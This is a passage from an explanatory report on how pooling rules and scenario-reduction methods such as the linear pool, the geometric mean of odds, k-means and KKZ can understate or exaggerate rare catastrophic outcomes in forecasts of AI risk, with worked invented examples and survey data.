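Forecasters may also give a whole distribution for a quantity, such as the number of deaths AI causes. Write *F*ᵢ(*x*) for the probability that forecaster *i* gives to the quantity being at most *x*. The linear pool averages these probabilities at each value of *x*:

*F*(*x*) = (*F*₁(*x*) + … + *F*ₙ(*x*)) / *n*.

*Quantile averaging* averages values instead. If *Q*ᵢ(*u*) is the value that forecaster *i* thinks the quantity has a chance *u* of falling below, then

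*Q*(*u*) = (*Q*₁(*u*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*u*)) / *n*.

In practice the organiser averages everyone's 5% points, then everyone's medians, then everyone's 95% points. The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the forecasters' probability densities *f*ᵢ(*x*), the heights of their curves, and takes the *n*th root:

*f*(*x*) = *c* × (*f*₁(*x*) × … × *f*ₙ(*x*))^(1/*n*),

where the constant *c* makes the total probability 100%. If there are only two possible outcomes, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of odds.

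In an invented example, two forecasters each give a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the first centred on 0 and the second on 4. A value above 5 would be a disaster. The first forecaster puts the chance of disaster at about 3 in 10 million, and the second puts it at 15.9%. The linear pool averages these probabilities, giving 7.9%. Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool both produce a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a 0.13% chance of disaster, about a sixtieth of the linear pool's figure.

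The new curve also implies a consensus that didn't exist. Each forecaster gives only a 6% chance to a value between 1.5 and 2.5, but the curve centred on 2 gives that range 38%. Something similar happens when an author writes a moderate scenario as a compromise between optimists and pessimists who both consider it unlikely.

The difference comes from the spread. The variance of the linear pool (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means, here 1 + 4 = 5. Quantile averaging leaves out the variance of the means. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the spread of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters are. If the second forecaster's curve were centred on 40, the quantile average would be just as narrow and would be centred on 20, where neither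 forecaster expects the answer to be.

Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool give different results when the forecasters are not equally certain. Suppose the second forecaster is less certain, with a standard deviation of 2, which raises her estimated probability of disaster from 16% to 31%.

| Rule (invented forecasters) | Chance of exceeding 5, equally confident | Chance of exceeding 5, second forecaster less certain |
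|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Quantile averaging | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.13% | 0.045% |

Her estimate of the danger has doubled, but the logarithmic pool's estimate has fallen by two thirds. The pool multiplies the forecasters' densities, which gives a narrow distribution more influence than a broad one, so the confident sceptic now dominates the result. The pool therefore gives less influence to broad distributions, even though they may well be more reasonable on a subject as uncertain as AI.

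Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing between the linear pool and quantile averaging based on why the forecasts differ. The linear pool suits forecasts that represent different hypotheses about how the world works, because it keeps their differences as part of the uncertainty. Quantile averaging suits noisy estimates of the same distribution, where the differences are errors that should cancel. Two people who disagree about whether advanced AI will be easy to control are closer to the first case, while two economists who estimate next year's inflation from the same data could fit the second.

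### Careless answers and informed dissent

The main argument for the median is that one bad answer can greatly distort an average. If one person on a panel of ten believes 0.1% but types 10%, the average (or linear pool) rises by almost a full percentage point, which may be more than the other nine forecasts contribute to it combined. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes equally weighted linear pools as vulnerable to malicious or uninformed forecasters.

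Such errors don't cancel out when probabilities are small. Someone whose considered view is 0.1% can overstate it by tens of percentage points but understate it by at most 0.1 points. In 2014 the psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave this as one reason why random error pushes average probabilities towards 50%, and noted that it doesn't do the same to medians. People's answers about very unlikely events are also especially erratic. The organisers of a large forecasting tournament explain in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero, but overweight them when asked to think about the possibility.

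The argument for the mean is that the highest answer may come from the person who knows most. For example, nine forecasters might put the chance that a government will adopt an unusual policy at 1%, while a tenth, a senior official in that government, says 90%. These answers are much stronger evidence that the policy will be adopted than ten answers of 10%, though the mean is about 10% in both cases. The median in the first case is 1%, the same as it would be without the official's answer.

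If every forecaster multiplies their own probability by the same harm, the average of their expected losses equals the mean probability times the harm. This is not generally true of the median. A government that budgets for disasters by expected loss and gives each adviser's view equal weight therefore needs the mean.

Both arguments are sound, but neither helps an organiser who sees an answer of 50% and doesn't know where it came from. The practical remedy is to ask the forecaster to explain the number, or to ask the question again in another form. Dropping the answer automatically skips this check and usually lowers the estimate. When the median is 1.5%, an answer can be at most 1.5 percentage points below it but as much as 98.5 points above it. For rare events, replacing the mean with the median will therefore nearly always lower the published risk. This is a correction if the high answers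 are noise, but if some of them are informed, their information is lost on every panel with the same lopsided spread.

### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling probabilities. In one of his examples, an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider with private information puts it at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The linear pool, which is the simple average of the two probabilities, is about 5% in both cases, so a tenfold difference in the better-informed forecast disappears. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

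Sevilla also relied on *external Bayesianity*, a property of the geometric mean of odds. If new evidence arrives and all the forecasters agree on how strongly it bears on the question, updating their forecasts and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. With the linear pool, the order can change the result, so the group as a whole doesn't respond to evidence as a single consistent forecaster would.

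His empirical evidence came mainly from a 2014 study in which Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about geopolitics. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than either the linear pool or the median. The rules ranked in the same order in a later comparison on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, where the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the linear pool 0.138 (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved scores more than the choice of rule did, lowering the linear pool's score to 0.122.

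The philosopher Toby Ord objected that a good Brier score does not guarantee a good decision. In his example, one option is worth 10 for certain, and the other is worth 500 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Two experts put *p* at 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so one should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5, so one should choose the certain 10.

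Then Ord lowered the second expert's estimate to one in a billion. The linear pool hardly moves, but the geometric mean of odds drops so far that one should refuse the gamble even for a prize a thousand times larger. Ord thought this "crazy", given that one of the two experts still sees a 10% chance of winning. If the 500 is instead a loss that a precaution costing 10 would prevent, then by the same arithmetic a government should skip the precaution because one of its two advisers is extremely confident that the loss won't happen.

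*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar case with less extreme numbers. In its example, two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%, and someone who knows nothing about the subject can't tell which to trust. Averaging the log odds gives 3.2%, which the essay considers a bad answer. It compares the situation to tossing a coin to decide whether to draw from an urn with 1% red balls or one with 10%. The chance of drawing red is then exactly 5.5%, the linear pool of the two forecasts.

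The best way to combine forecasts depends on what someone will calculate from them, and Ord didn't claim that the linear pool is always right. For example, if two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, the linear pool implies that the institution will last about 20 years. Taken separately, the experts' estimates imply 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years.

He also gave a case in which every kind of average fails. Three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each reports a 50% chance that the third player will win. Either of them would have reported 0% if they had the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Every average of 50% and 50% is still 50%.

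Sevilla agreed that the linear pool is correct when forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, exactly one of which is true. He still preferred the geometric mean of odds for forecasters who had already taken one another's arguments into account, though with less confidence than before. He acknowledged that his evidence didn't establish exactly when each rule is better.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to interpret very small probabilities. One participant argued that competent forecasters would almost never differ as widely as in Ord's examples, and that anyone who bets heavily on one in a billion probably knows something. Ord replied that scientific experts often report a calculated result, such as one in a trillion, as their probability without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong. A safety engineer could make the same mistake with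 a model of an AI system's failures. If forecasts were then combined using the geometric mean of odds, the omission would lower the combined estimate as though it were strong evidence.

Sevilla's exception seems to apply to much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe. Many forecasts depend on a few contested assumptions, such as whether highly capable systems will pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and experts on both sides have heard the opposing arguments without changing their views. This favours using the linear pool to calculate expected loss, though the assumptions are rarely so exclusive that exactly one forecaster can be right.

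### Tests of accuracy

The evidence conflicts on how best to combine forecast distributions. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared the linear pool, which averages probabilities, with quantile averaging on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better both where the linear pool was too narrow and where it was too wide.

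Cooke found nearly the opposite in 49 studies with 530 experts on subjects ranging from volcanic eruptions to ice sheets. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answered 580 questions from their own fields to which the researchers knew the answers. Cooke tested whether those answers fell inside the pooled ranges about as often as they should. Quantile averaging failed a standard statistical test of this in 28 of the 49 studies, and the equally weighted linear pool failed in two. A pool that gave more weight to experts who did well on the questions with known answers failed in three.

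Overconfidence explains much of Cooke's result. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed the same test individually. When people's ranges are too narrow, averaging them gives another narrow range, whereas the linear pool widens wherever people disagree. If the individual forecasts are well calibrated, this extra width makes the pooled forecast too wide. Howerton and colleagues cite the theoretical result that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is itself calibrated only if the forecasts are identical. Economists forecast growth and inflation repeatedly and can learn from their errors. AI experts haven't had that practice with catastrophes, so Cooke's experts are probably the better comparison.

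The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub provided a larger test. From December 2020 it asked between four and nine teams per round to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead, usually under four scenarios. It used a trimmed linear pool to combine most of the projections. *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years* describes how the organisers dropped the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each possible value and averaged the others.

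*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) found that the trimmed pool's 95% intervals contained the actual number of weekly cases 79% of the time, against 40% for the median single model. Ideally, they would contain it 95% of the time. The figures for hospital admissions and deaths were almost the same. The trimmed pool also did better than an untrimmed pool and a median version of quantile averaging.

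This is good evidence for keeping the differences between models, and some evidence for light trimming, but it would be rash to apply the evidence for trimming to catastrophes. If one team of nine expects a far worse outbreak than the others, the organisers drop its probability at every high value, which removes the only forecast that gave the extreme outcome much weight. Trimming improves average performance over thousands of ordinary weeks, in which that team would usually have been wrong.

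Howerton and colleagues wanted to test how well the models worked when a scenario's assumptions held, so they excluded the weeks after a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant. That removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. Unanticipated variants had overturned the assumptions of seven of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. The exclusion was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the worst surprises from the test. Pooling can preserve the disagreement among models within a scenario, but it can't add a future that no scenario describes.

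Some researchers *extremise* the pooled forecast, moving it away from the middle. Baron and colleagues argued that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and cautiously stays near 50%. If ten people have ten different reasons to expect an event and each says 70%, their combined evidence supports a higher figure. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, because it doesn't behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information. They recommend moving the average away from the *marginal mean*, roughly the forecast someone would make with no specific evidence.

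A common method raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. In the 2014 geopolitical study this gave the best scores of any method tested. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 brought no clear benefit.

Extremising can be dangerous for rare events. The invented panel of ten has a geometric mean of odds of 1.9%, or about 1 to 51. With a power of 2.5, the odds become about 1 to 18,500, a probability of 0.005%, which is lower than anyone on the panel gave. This calculation moves the forecast away from 50%, which makes little sense as a starting point for a catastrophe that has never happened. If an uninformed forecaster would say 0.1%, the panel's 1.9% is above the starting point, and extremising away from 0.1% with the same power gives 63%. The same ten answers can therefore produce 0.005% or 63%, depending on what we assume people would believe without evidence.

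None of these studies tests rare catastrophes directly, and a small test is likely to favour whichever rule shrinks the tail most. Suppose the true chance is 1% on each of 20 independent questions. There is an 82% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rule with the lowest estimates gets the best score, even if those estimates are far too low. Larger tests help slowly. After 100 questions with no event, the evidence favours a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% by a factor of only about 2.5, and there is no prospect of 100 comparable trials for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

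### What pooling did to AI risk estimates

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. A reader who sees only the median would not guess that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

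The gap was wider in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It ended a month before ChatGPT was released. The 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and earned prizes for persuading others. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the chance that AI causes each outcome by 2100.

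| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.38% | 3% |

Medians were an understandable choice for answers this scattered. On extinction, 5% of the non-zero answers were below about one in a million, and 5% were above about 37%. Seven of the 163 answers were exactly zero. With the zeros removed and each answer converted to an annual risk, the mean was 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%. The mean was about 22 times the geometric mean of odds. Unlike on the invented panel, the geometric mean of odds was below the median, because a few participants gave extremely small probabilities.

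A median also depends on who is in the group. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1% across all participants, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. It would have been higher if the organisers had recruited twice as many AI experts. The organisers published separate medians for the two groups, which show the disagreement between the groups but not the disagreement within each.

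Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. This makes it hard to regard the differences as random error, since people who had misread the question or guessed carelessly had many chances to correct themselves. But the persistence of the disagreement doesn't show that the high answers were informed. Karger and colleagues suspect that both sides were looking for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, and found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were.

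These figures are now dated. LEAP's 2026 median of 10% by 2100 is not directly comparable with the tournament experts' 12%, although both use the same threshold of a tenth of humanity. The tournament's forecast covered every speed of progress, whereas LEAP's assumes rapid progress up to 2030. Such assumptions can change forecasts substantially. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to replace human labour cheaply, would arrive by 2070.

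An organiser might try to avoid choosing between the mean and the median by giving more weight to better forecasters. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the tournament provisionally identified better forecasters by scoring how accurately participants predicted each other's answers. Among the AI experts, the five people in the top fifth on this measure had a median forecast of 3% for the catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the experts. Weighting by this score would remove most of the experts' concern from the estimate on the basis of five people's forecasts. The score also measures skill at predicting opinion, which may have little to do with skill at predicting AI.

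Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median forecast was substantially more accurate than the typical individual one. Part of that accuracy came from questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, where low estimates score well. The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

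The experts had given more probability to that surprise, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimate of long-term risk. Weighting people by their short-term record would therefore leave the disagreement over AI catastrophe roughly unchanged.

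## Reducing a range of futures to a few representative cases

A pooled forecast can cover thousands of possible futures, far too many to describe in a report and often too many for a computer to process. *Scenario reduction* replaces them with a few weighted representatives. Electricity planners routinely use algorithms for this, because finding the best plan for thousands of combinations of demand and price takes too long. Scenario writers do something similar by judgment. For example, a British government team picked a few AI scenarios from 32 combinations of assumptions. An algorithm follows explicit rules, so one can trace exactly where it drops a rare catastrophe.

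### Distances, groups and weights

The analyst first chooses a *distance*, a measure of how different two futures are. The analyst then sorts the futures into groups whose members are close together, chooses a representative for each group, and assigns it the group's total probability. If 25 of 100 equally likely futures fall into one group, its representative has a weight of 25%.

The most popular way to form the groups is *k-means*, where *k* is the number of groups. The computer picks *k* futures at random as provisional centres and assigns every future to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, reassigns the futures, and repeats until the groups stop improving. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between the futures and their centres. Because the result depends on the random start, analysts usually run the procedure many times and keep the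 best result.

A centre in k-means is an average, so it may not match any of the original futures. If half the futures in a group are booms and half are collapses, their average is an economy with ordinary growth. *K-medoids* requires each representative to be one of the original futures. Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei (2021) point out in *Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization* that this guarantees the representative could really happen. However, k-means is much faster.

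Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues (2017), in *Scenario Reduction Revisited*, treat reduction as a transport problem. They imagine moving the probability from the original futures to the representatives, and look for the representatives that require the least work. In the simplest version, the work is

*d* = the smallest possible sum of *π*ᵢⱼ × *D*ᵢⱼ,

where *π*ᵢⱼ is the probability moved from future *i* to representative *j*, and *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them. This quantity is the *Wasserstein distance* between the full set and the reduced one.

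Rare futures disappear because the formula weights distance by probability. Moving a 1% catastrophe to a representative 10 units away adds 0.1 to the total, the same as moving a 10% group by one unit. A rare future gets its own representative only if it is far enough from the others to make up for its low probability, and that depends on how the analyst measures distance.

### A hundred futures reduced to three

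In an invented example, a panel produces 100 equally likely futures and scores each one for harm from 1 to 5. Forty futures score 1, 35 score 2, 20 score 3, four score 4, and one, the catastrophe, scores 5. The report has room for three cases.

K-means on the scores gives the groups {1}, {2} and {3, 4, 5}. The average score in the last group is 3.24, and the closest actual futures score 3. The report therefore describes futures with scores of 1, 2 and 3, weighted 40%, 35% and 25%. The arithmetic is correct, but the report would probably label the last future "moderate" even though its 25% weight includes the catastrophe.

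Now suppose that the five scores stand for losses of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 100,000. The true expected loss is

0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.04 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,063.9.

The three representatives give

0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 28.9.

The reduced set understates the expected loss by a factor of 37, mostly because the catastrophe accounted for 94% of it.

If the analyst runs k-means on the losses instead, the groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5}. The catastrophe now has its own group, with the correct weight of 1%. If a future that scores 2 represents the first group, the expected loss is about 1,050, within 2% of the true value. But 95 of the 100 futures are now a single case, so the report no longer distinguishes between the likely outcomes.

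Both calculations use the same futures but measure the distance between them differently. Measured by score, the catastrophe is one step from its nearest neighbour, just as a score of 1 is one step from a score of 2. Measured by loss, it is 99,000 units from its nearest neighbour, while the other two futures are nine units apart.

Analysts often take logarithms of quantities that vary this much, but here grouping by the logarithms gives the same three groups as grouping by the scores. With four groups, k-means on the scores gives {1}, {2}, {3} and {4, 5}, so the catastrophe still shares a group. If a future that scores 4 represents that group, the expected loss is about 74. The catastrophe gets its own group only when there are five groups, one for each score.

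This matters because risk registers commonly score harm from 1 to 5. Descriptions of AI futures can make the problem worse by including many features that have little to do with harm. In a study with 14 features, like the one by Kilian and colleagues, two futures could match on 13 and differ only in whether people keep control of AI systems. If every feature counts equally, those two futures will count as very similar, and an algorithm will tend to merge them.

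Grouping by loss has its own difficulty, because someone has to estimate the loss in every future. Experts who disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible may also disagree about how bad it would be. But the estimates don't have to be exact. In the invented set, the catastrophe would get its own group even if its loss were 10,000 instead of 100,000.

### What averaging removes

The *law of total variance* gives the amount of spread that a reduction removes. If *X* is the harm in a future and *G* is the group it belongs to, then

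Var(*X*) = Var(E[*X* | *G*]) + E[Var(*X* | *G*)].

The term Var(E[*X* | *G*]) is the variance between the groups' averages, and E[Var(*X* | *G*)] is the average variance within the groups. Replacing every future with its group's average reduces the second term to zero. That term can't be negative, so the reduced set never has more variance than the original, and it has less whenever a group contains futures with different levels of harm.

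In the invented set, the scores have a variance of 0.842, of which 0.776 lies between the groups {1}, {2} and {3, 4, 5} and 0.066 lies within them. Three cases therefore preserve 92% of the variance in the scores, but only 3.4% of the variance in the losses. Most analysts who checked only the scores would consider this reduction excellent, and could miss that it removes almost all the variation in losses.

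Averaging the losses themselves preserves the expected loss. The average loss in {3, 4, 5} is 4,240, and giving it a weight of 25% restores the total of 1,063.9. But none of the 100 futures has a loss of 4,240. A reader would mistake a rare, very large loss for a frequent, smaller one, and this confusion led Kaplan and Garrick to reject expected loss as a definition of risk.

Averaging has a more consistent effect on planning for the worst case. In *Optimal Scenario Reduction for One- and Two-Stage Robust Optimization*, Goerigk and Khosravi (2022) study planners who judge each plan by its cost in the worst scenario on their list. If a plan's cost is a weighted sum of the scenario's prices, and every representative is an average of original scenarios, the worst case among the representatives can cost less than the true worst case but never more. This one-directional error is the kind of systematic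 bias one would need to show for scenario summaries in general.

Goerigk and Khosravi tested the effect of reducing 100 scenarios to five. They drew random plans, calculated each plan's worst-case cost under the full set and the reduced one, and measured the correlation between the two. With evenly scattered scenarios, k-means achieved a correlation of 95.5%. When each scenario had a 5% chance of having all its costs doubled, the correlation for k-means fell to 86.1%, while a method they had designed for worst-case planning reached 99.1%. Doubled costs are mild outliers compared with the losses in an AI catastrophe, but the data were artificial and a correlation only shows whether the reduced set ranks plans correctly.

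### Three points on a curve

A forecast of a quantity is often a probability curve, which analysts may reduce to a low, a middle and a high value. One rule puts weights of 30%, 40% and 30% on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the values that the quantity has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. *Reexamining Discrete Approximations* notes that the oil and gas industry uses this rule heavily.

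For a normal distribution (the bell curve), the rule gives the exact mean and about 98.5% of the variance. Bickel, Lake and Lehman (2011) show in *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* that the rule has no theoretical justification for any other distribution. They document its errors for the *lognormal*, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Lognormals suit quantities that could easily be several times larger or smaller than expected, such as the size of an oil field.

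If a lognormal has a median of 1, its shape depends only on *σ* (sigma), the standard deviation of the logarithm. The 10th and 90th percentiles are e^(−1.28*σ*) and e^(1.28*σ*), and the true mean is e^(*σ*²/2). For *σ* = 1, the rule gives

0.3 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 3.60 = 1.56,

compared with a true mean of 1.65. That error of about 5% may be tolerable. For *σ* = 2, the rule gives 4.3 when the true mean is 7.4.

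Two other rules help show where the error comes from. The 25-50-25 rule puts less weight on the same outer percentiles. The Pearson–Tukey rule, one of the approximations Keefer and Bodily (1983) consider, puts 63% on the median and 18.5% on each of the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Estimate of the mean (lognormal with median 1) | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 | *σ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-50-25 | 1.47 | 3.8 | 12 |
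| 30-40-30 | 1.56 | 4.3 | 14 |
| Pearson–Tukey | 1.62 | 5.6 | 26 |
| True mean | 1.65 | 7.4 | 90 |

All three rules understate the mean, and the errors grow quickly as the distribution widens. When *σ* is 2, the highest tenth of outcomes accounts for 76% of the mean, and the highest hundredth alone accounts for 37%. The 30-40-30 rule represents the entire highest tenth by its lowest point, the 90th percentile. Giving that point a weight of 30% makes up for some of the shortfall, but it overstates the probability of a fairly bad outcome and still leaves out very bad ones.

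Forecasts of deaths from AI might run from none to hundreds of millions, which would probably make them even wider than a lognormal with *σ* = 3. *Discretization Precision and Assessment Error* tested several rules on percentiles that contained errors, as guesses about such a quantity probably would, and found that the choice of rule still matters, particularly for preserving the variance. But better weights can't fully solve the problem, because three percentiles, like the three numbers in a LEAP forecast, don't determine the tail.

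### How much a few cases can represent

Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues also worked out how bad a reduction can be even with the best possible representatives. Suppose *n* equally likely futures all lie within a distance *r* of some central point, and an analyst reduces them to *m*. When distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets is at most

*r* × √((*n* − *m*) / (*n* − 1)).

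For 100 futures, the limit is *r* with one representative, 0.985*r* with four and 0.953*r* with ten, so in the worst case four scenarios are barely better than one. To bring the limit below half of *r*, the analyst would have to keep 76 of the 100 futures.

That worst case occurs when all the futures are equally far apart, so that no grouping brings similar ones together. A set of 100 futures can be equally far apart only if at least 99 numbers describe each future. With fewer, the limit is often too pessimistic. The invented set has one number per future, and its three groups leave an error of only 3% of *r* on the scale of scores. But when Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues drew random sets of 100 points and used a version of the measure that squares the distances, the error approached the limit as they raised the number of dimensions from 25 to 100.

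Descriptions of AI futures that use around a dozen features lie between these extremes. The result gives some reason to doubt that four scenarios can represent a rich set of futures, even the ordinary ones, but it doesn't measure the loss of the tail separately from the overall error. In the invented set, the summary left out the catastrophe even though the overall error on the scores was small.

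### Measuring the tail directly

To keep the tail, an analyst can include it in the quantity that the reduction tries to preserve. The usual measure is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. For a level *α*, such as 95%, the *value-at-risk* *v* is the smallest loss that the outcome has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. If future *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and loss *x*ᵢ, then

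CVaR = *v* + (1 / (1 − *α*)) × the sum of *p*ᵢ × max(*x*ᵢ − *v*, 0).

In the invented set, 95 futures have losses of 100 or less, so the value-at-risk is 100. The worst 5% consists of four losses of 1,000 and one of 100,000, so the CVaR, which is their average, is 20,800. After k-means on the scores, the value-at-risk is still 100, but the CVaR has fallen to 100. Someone checking only the value-at-risk would miss the problem, because that measure depends on where the tail begins and not on how far it extends.

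Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Iterative Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework*, argue that standard reduction methods favour the centre of the distribution and so often exclude extreme scenarios. They tested this on a simulated *virtual power plant*, a collection of wind turbines and batteries managed by one operator, who has to decide a day ahead how much electricity to trade without knowing what demand and prices will be.

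The researchers reduced 400 possible days to 20. They counted 19 of the 400 days as worst cases because the costs on those days were above the 95% value-at-risk. For each reduced set, they found the best trading plan and calculated how much worse it performed over all 400 days than the best plan for the full set. They measured performance as expected cost plus half the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

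| Reduction method | Worst days kept, out of 19 | Shortfall compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Five methods that group days with similar demand and prices | 0 | 1.37% to 2.74% |
| Zhuang and colleagues' method | 3 | 0.73% |
| An earlier method that concentrates on the tail | 9 | 8.86% |

The five zeros are weaker evidence than they look. A random choice of 20 days would have kept about one worst day on average, and none around 37% of the time. The five methods also used the same 400 days and share the same basic approach, so they aren't five independent tests.

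The loss from leaving out the tail was small here, at most 2.74%. Unlike a catastrophe in the invented set, a very bad day for an electricity trader isn't thousands of times worse than an ordinary one. A second test by the same team suggests that rare cases can still matter. They reduced 100 days to ten representative days and then removed these one at a time. Removing one with a weight of 1% increased the shortfall by 0.52 percentage points, while removing one with a weight of 30% increased it by 0.45.

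The method that kept the most extreme days produced the worst plan because it underrepresented ordinary days, which make up most of the expected cost. A government that planned for AI using only catastrophe scenarios could similarly neglect harms that might be far more likely, such as unemployment.

### Choosing cases that are far apart

Climate researchers also have to choose a few cases, because they often can't run a flood or crop model on every available climate simulation. Cannon (2015), in *Selecting GCM Scenarios that Span the Range of Changes*, compared k-means with a method that deliberately chooses simulations far from one another, using changes in 27 measures of extreme weather between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. He notes that k-means is biased towards large groups of similar simulations, so it tends to describe the middle of the range. To cover the changes that at least 90% of the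 simulations spanned, the spread-out method needed 40% fewer simulations than k-means, on average across 21 regions of the world.

In the spread-out method, known as KKZ after its inventors, the analyst first picks the simulation closest to the overall average, and then the one farthest from it. The analyst then repeatedly adds the remaining simulation that is farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour. Enlarging the set never removes a simulation already in it, whereas k-means may produce an entirely different selection when *k* goes from five to six.

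Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Transferability of climate simulation uncertainty to hydrological impacts*, tested both methods on 50 simulations and two river basins. For the Xiangjiang basin in southern China, they counted how many simulations each method needed to cover an average of 90% of the range in 31 climate variables. KKZ needed 10, k-means needed 23 and random selection needed 29. For river flows, which a separate model calculates from the climate, KKZ needed 13 and k-means needed 26. At some subset sizes, k-means covered less of the range in river flows than random selection did.

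Their results also show that the choice of distance matters in real cases. Rain drives the Xiangjiang's floods, so the researchers tried removing the 16 temperature variables from the distance. KKZ then needed only six simulations to cover the river flows. In a Quebec basin where melting snow causes the floods, removing temperature made the coverage worse. For AI, the equivalent would be to leave out features that have little effect on harm, which requires some theory of how the harm happens.

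Testing how much of the range a subset covers favours KKZ, because the method selects for extremes. Wang and colleagues found that k-means was slightly better at preserving the average of all the simulations, and that KKZ was more likely to pick outliers. *Towards a balancing performance, uncertainty coverage, and spatial consistency*, by Lagos-Castro, Macian-Sorribes and colleagues (2026), likewise finds that no method of choosing climate models is best on every criterion.

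In the invented set of 100 futures, KKZ keeps the catastrophe even when futures are compared by score. It first selects a future that scores 2, the closest to the average of 1.91, and then selects the catastrophe. Scores of 1, 3 and 4 tie for third place. Suppose the analyst takes a future that scores 1 and gives each representative the weight of the futures nearest to it. The four futures that score 4 are closer to the catastrophe than to a score of 2, so their weight raises the catastrophe's share from 1% to 5%. The expected loss rises to about 5,006, nearly five times the true figure.

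A method that chooses spread-out cases can preserve a tail, but it can also exaggerate it. The problem is worse if the report gives no weights, because some readers will assume the cases are equally likely. Analysts can use KKZ to decide which futures to describe, but they should take the probabilities from the original forecast.

### Grouping by decision, and keeping a case by rule

Another approach, *decision-based clustering*, groups futures that call for similar decisions. The analyst first works out the best decision for each future, as if the planner knew it was coming. One scenario might represent two AI futures in which different countries lead, if both need the same emergency plan. Futures with identical economic growth might belong in separate groups if only one of them requires a way to shut down data centres.

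Keutchayan and colleagues group futures by cost. They find the best plan for each future and calculate what that plan would cost in every other future. They then form groups in which the cost in the representative future is close to the group's average. They tested this on 100 randomly generated transport networks, for which a planner had to choose routes before knowing the demand. When they reduced 75 possible patterns of demand to ten, their method led to a plan within 10% of the best one for 86 networks, compared with 36 for k-means.

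But their ten patterns overestimated the average demand in every network, whereas k-means matched it exactly. A set of scenarios can therefore be good for making a decision and misleading as a description of what is likely. A published report on AI has many readers who face different decisions, so its scenarios can't be tuned to just one. Grouping futures by decision can also leave out a catastrophe that a minister may want to know is possible. If nothing the ministry can do would change the outcome, every decision is equally good in that future, so that future can go in any group.

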